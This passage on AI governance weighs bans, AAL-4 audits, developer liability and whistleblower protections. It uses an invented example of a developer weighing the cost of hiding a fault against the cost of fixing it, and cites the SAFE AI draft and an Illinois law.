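A legislature can ban uses that no safeguard would make acceptable, as the EU has done for certain kinds of social scoring. Officials then don't have to decide whether a company's safeguards are good enough, but they still have to find out who is breaking the ban. That is fairly easy when a city puts up facial recognition cameras, but very hard when a company trains a forbidden model in its own data centre. Enforcing a ban on dangerous training would therefore require something like an AAL-4 audit.

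Liability can give a developer a financial reason to fix faults. In the earlier invented example, a developer saved money by hiding a fault that would cost 200,000 euros to fix, because hiding it carried a 5% chance of losing 2 million. If the fault also did 10 million euros of damage to strangers and the law made the developer pay for all of it, the possible loss would rise to 12 million and the average cost of hiding the fault would be 600,000. Fixing it would then be cheaper. The SAFE AI draft moves toward such a law by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

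Unlike an audit, liability does not need an official to decide in advance which tests a company should run. But victims have to discover and prove what caused the harm, and a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than the company owns. Audits could help with the first problem by creating records that a court can examine.

Employees can reveal problems that an auditor did not think to ask about. The Illinois law forbids developers from stopping or punishing staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to state or federal authorities. It also protects reports to managers and to colleagues with the authority to investigate. Whistleblowers may misunderstand what they have seen or hold a grudge, so someone with access still has to check their claims. The outside auditor would be well placed to do this, but the law does not protect reports made to the auditor. Safety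 staff at OpenAI who warned an auditor such as METR directly, for example, would need another source of legal protection.
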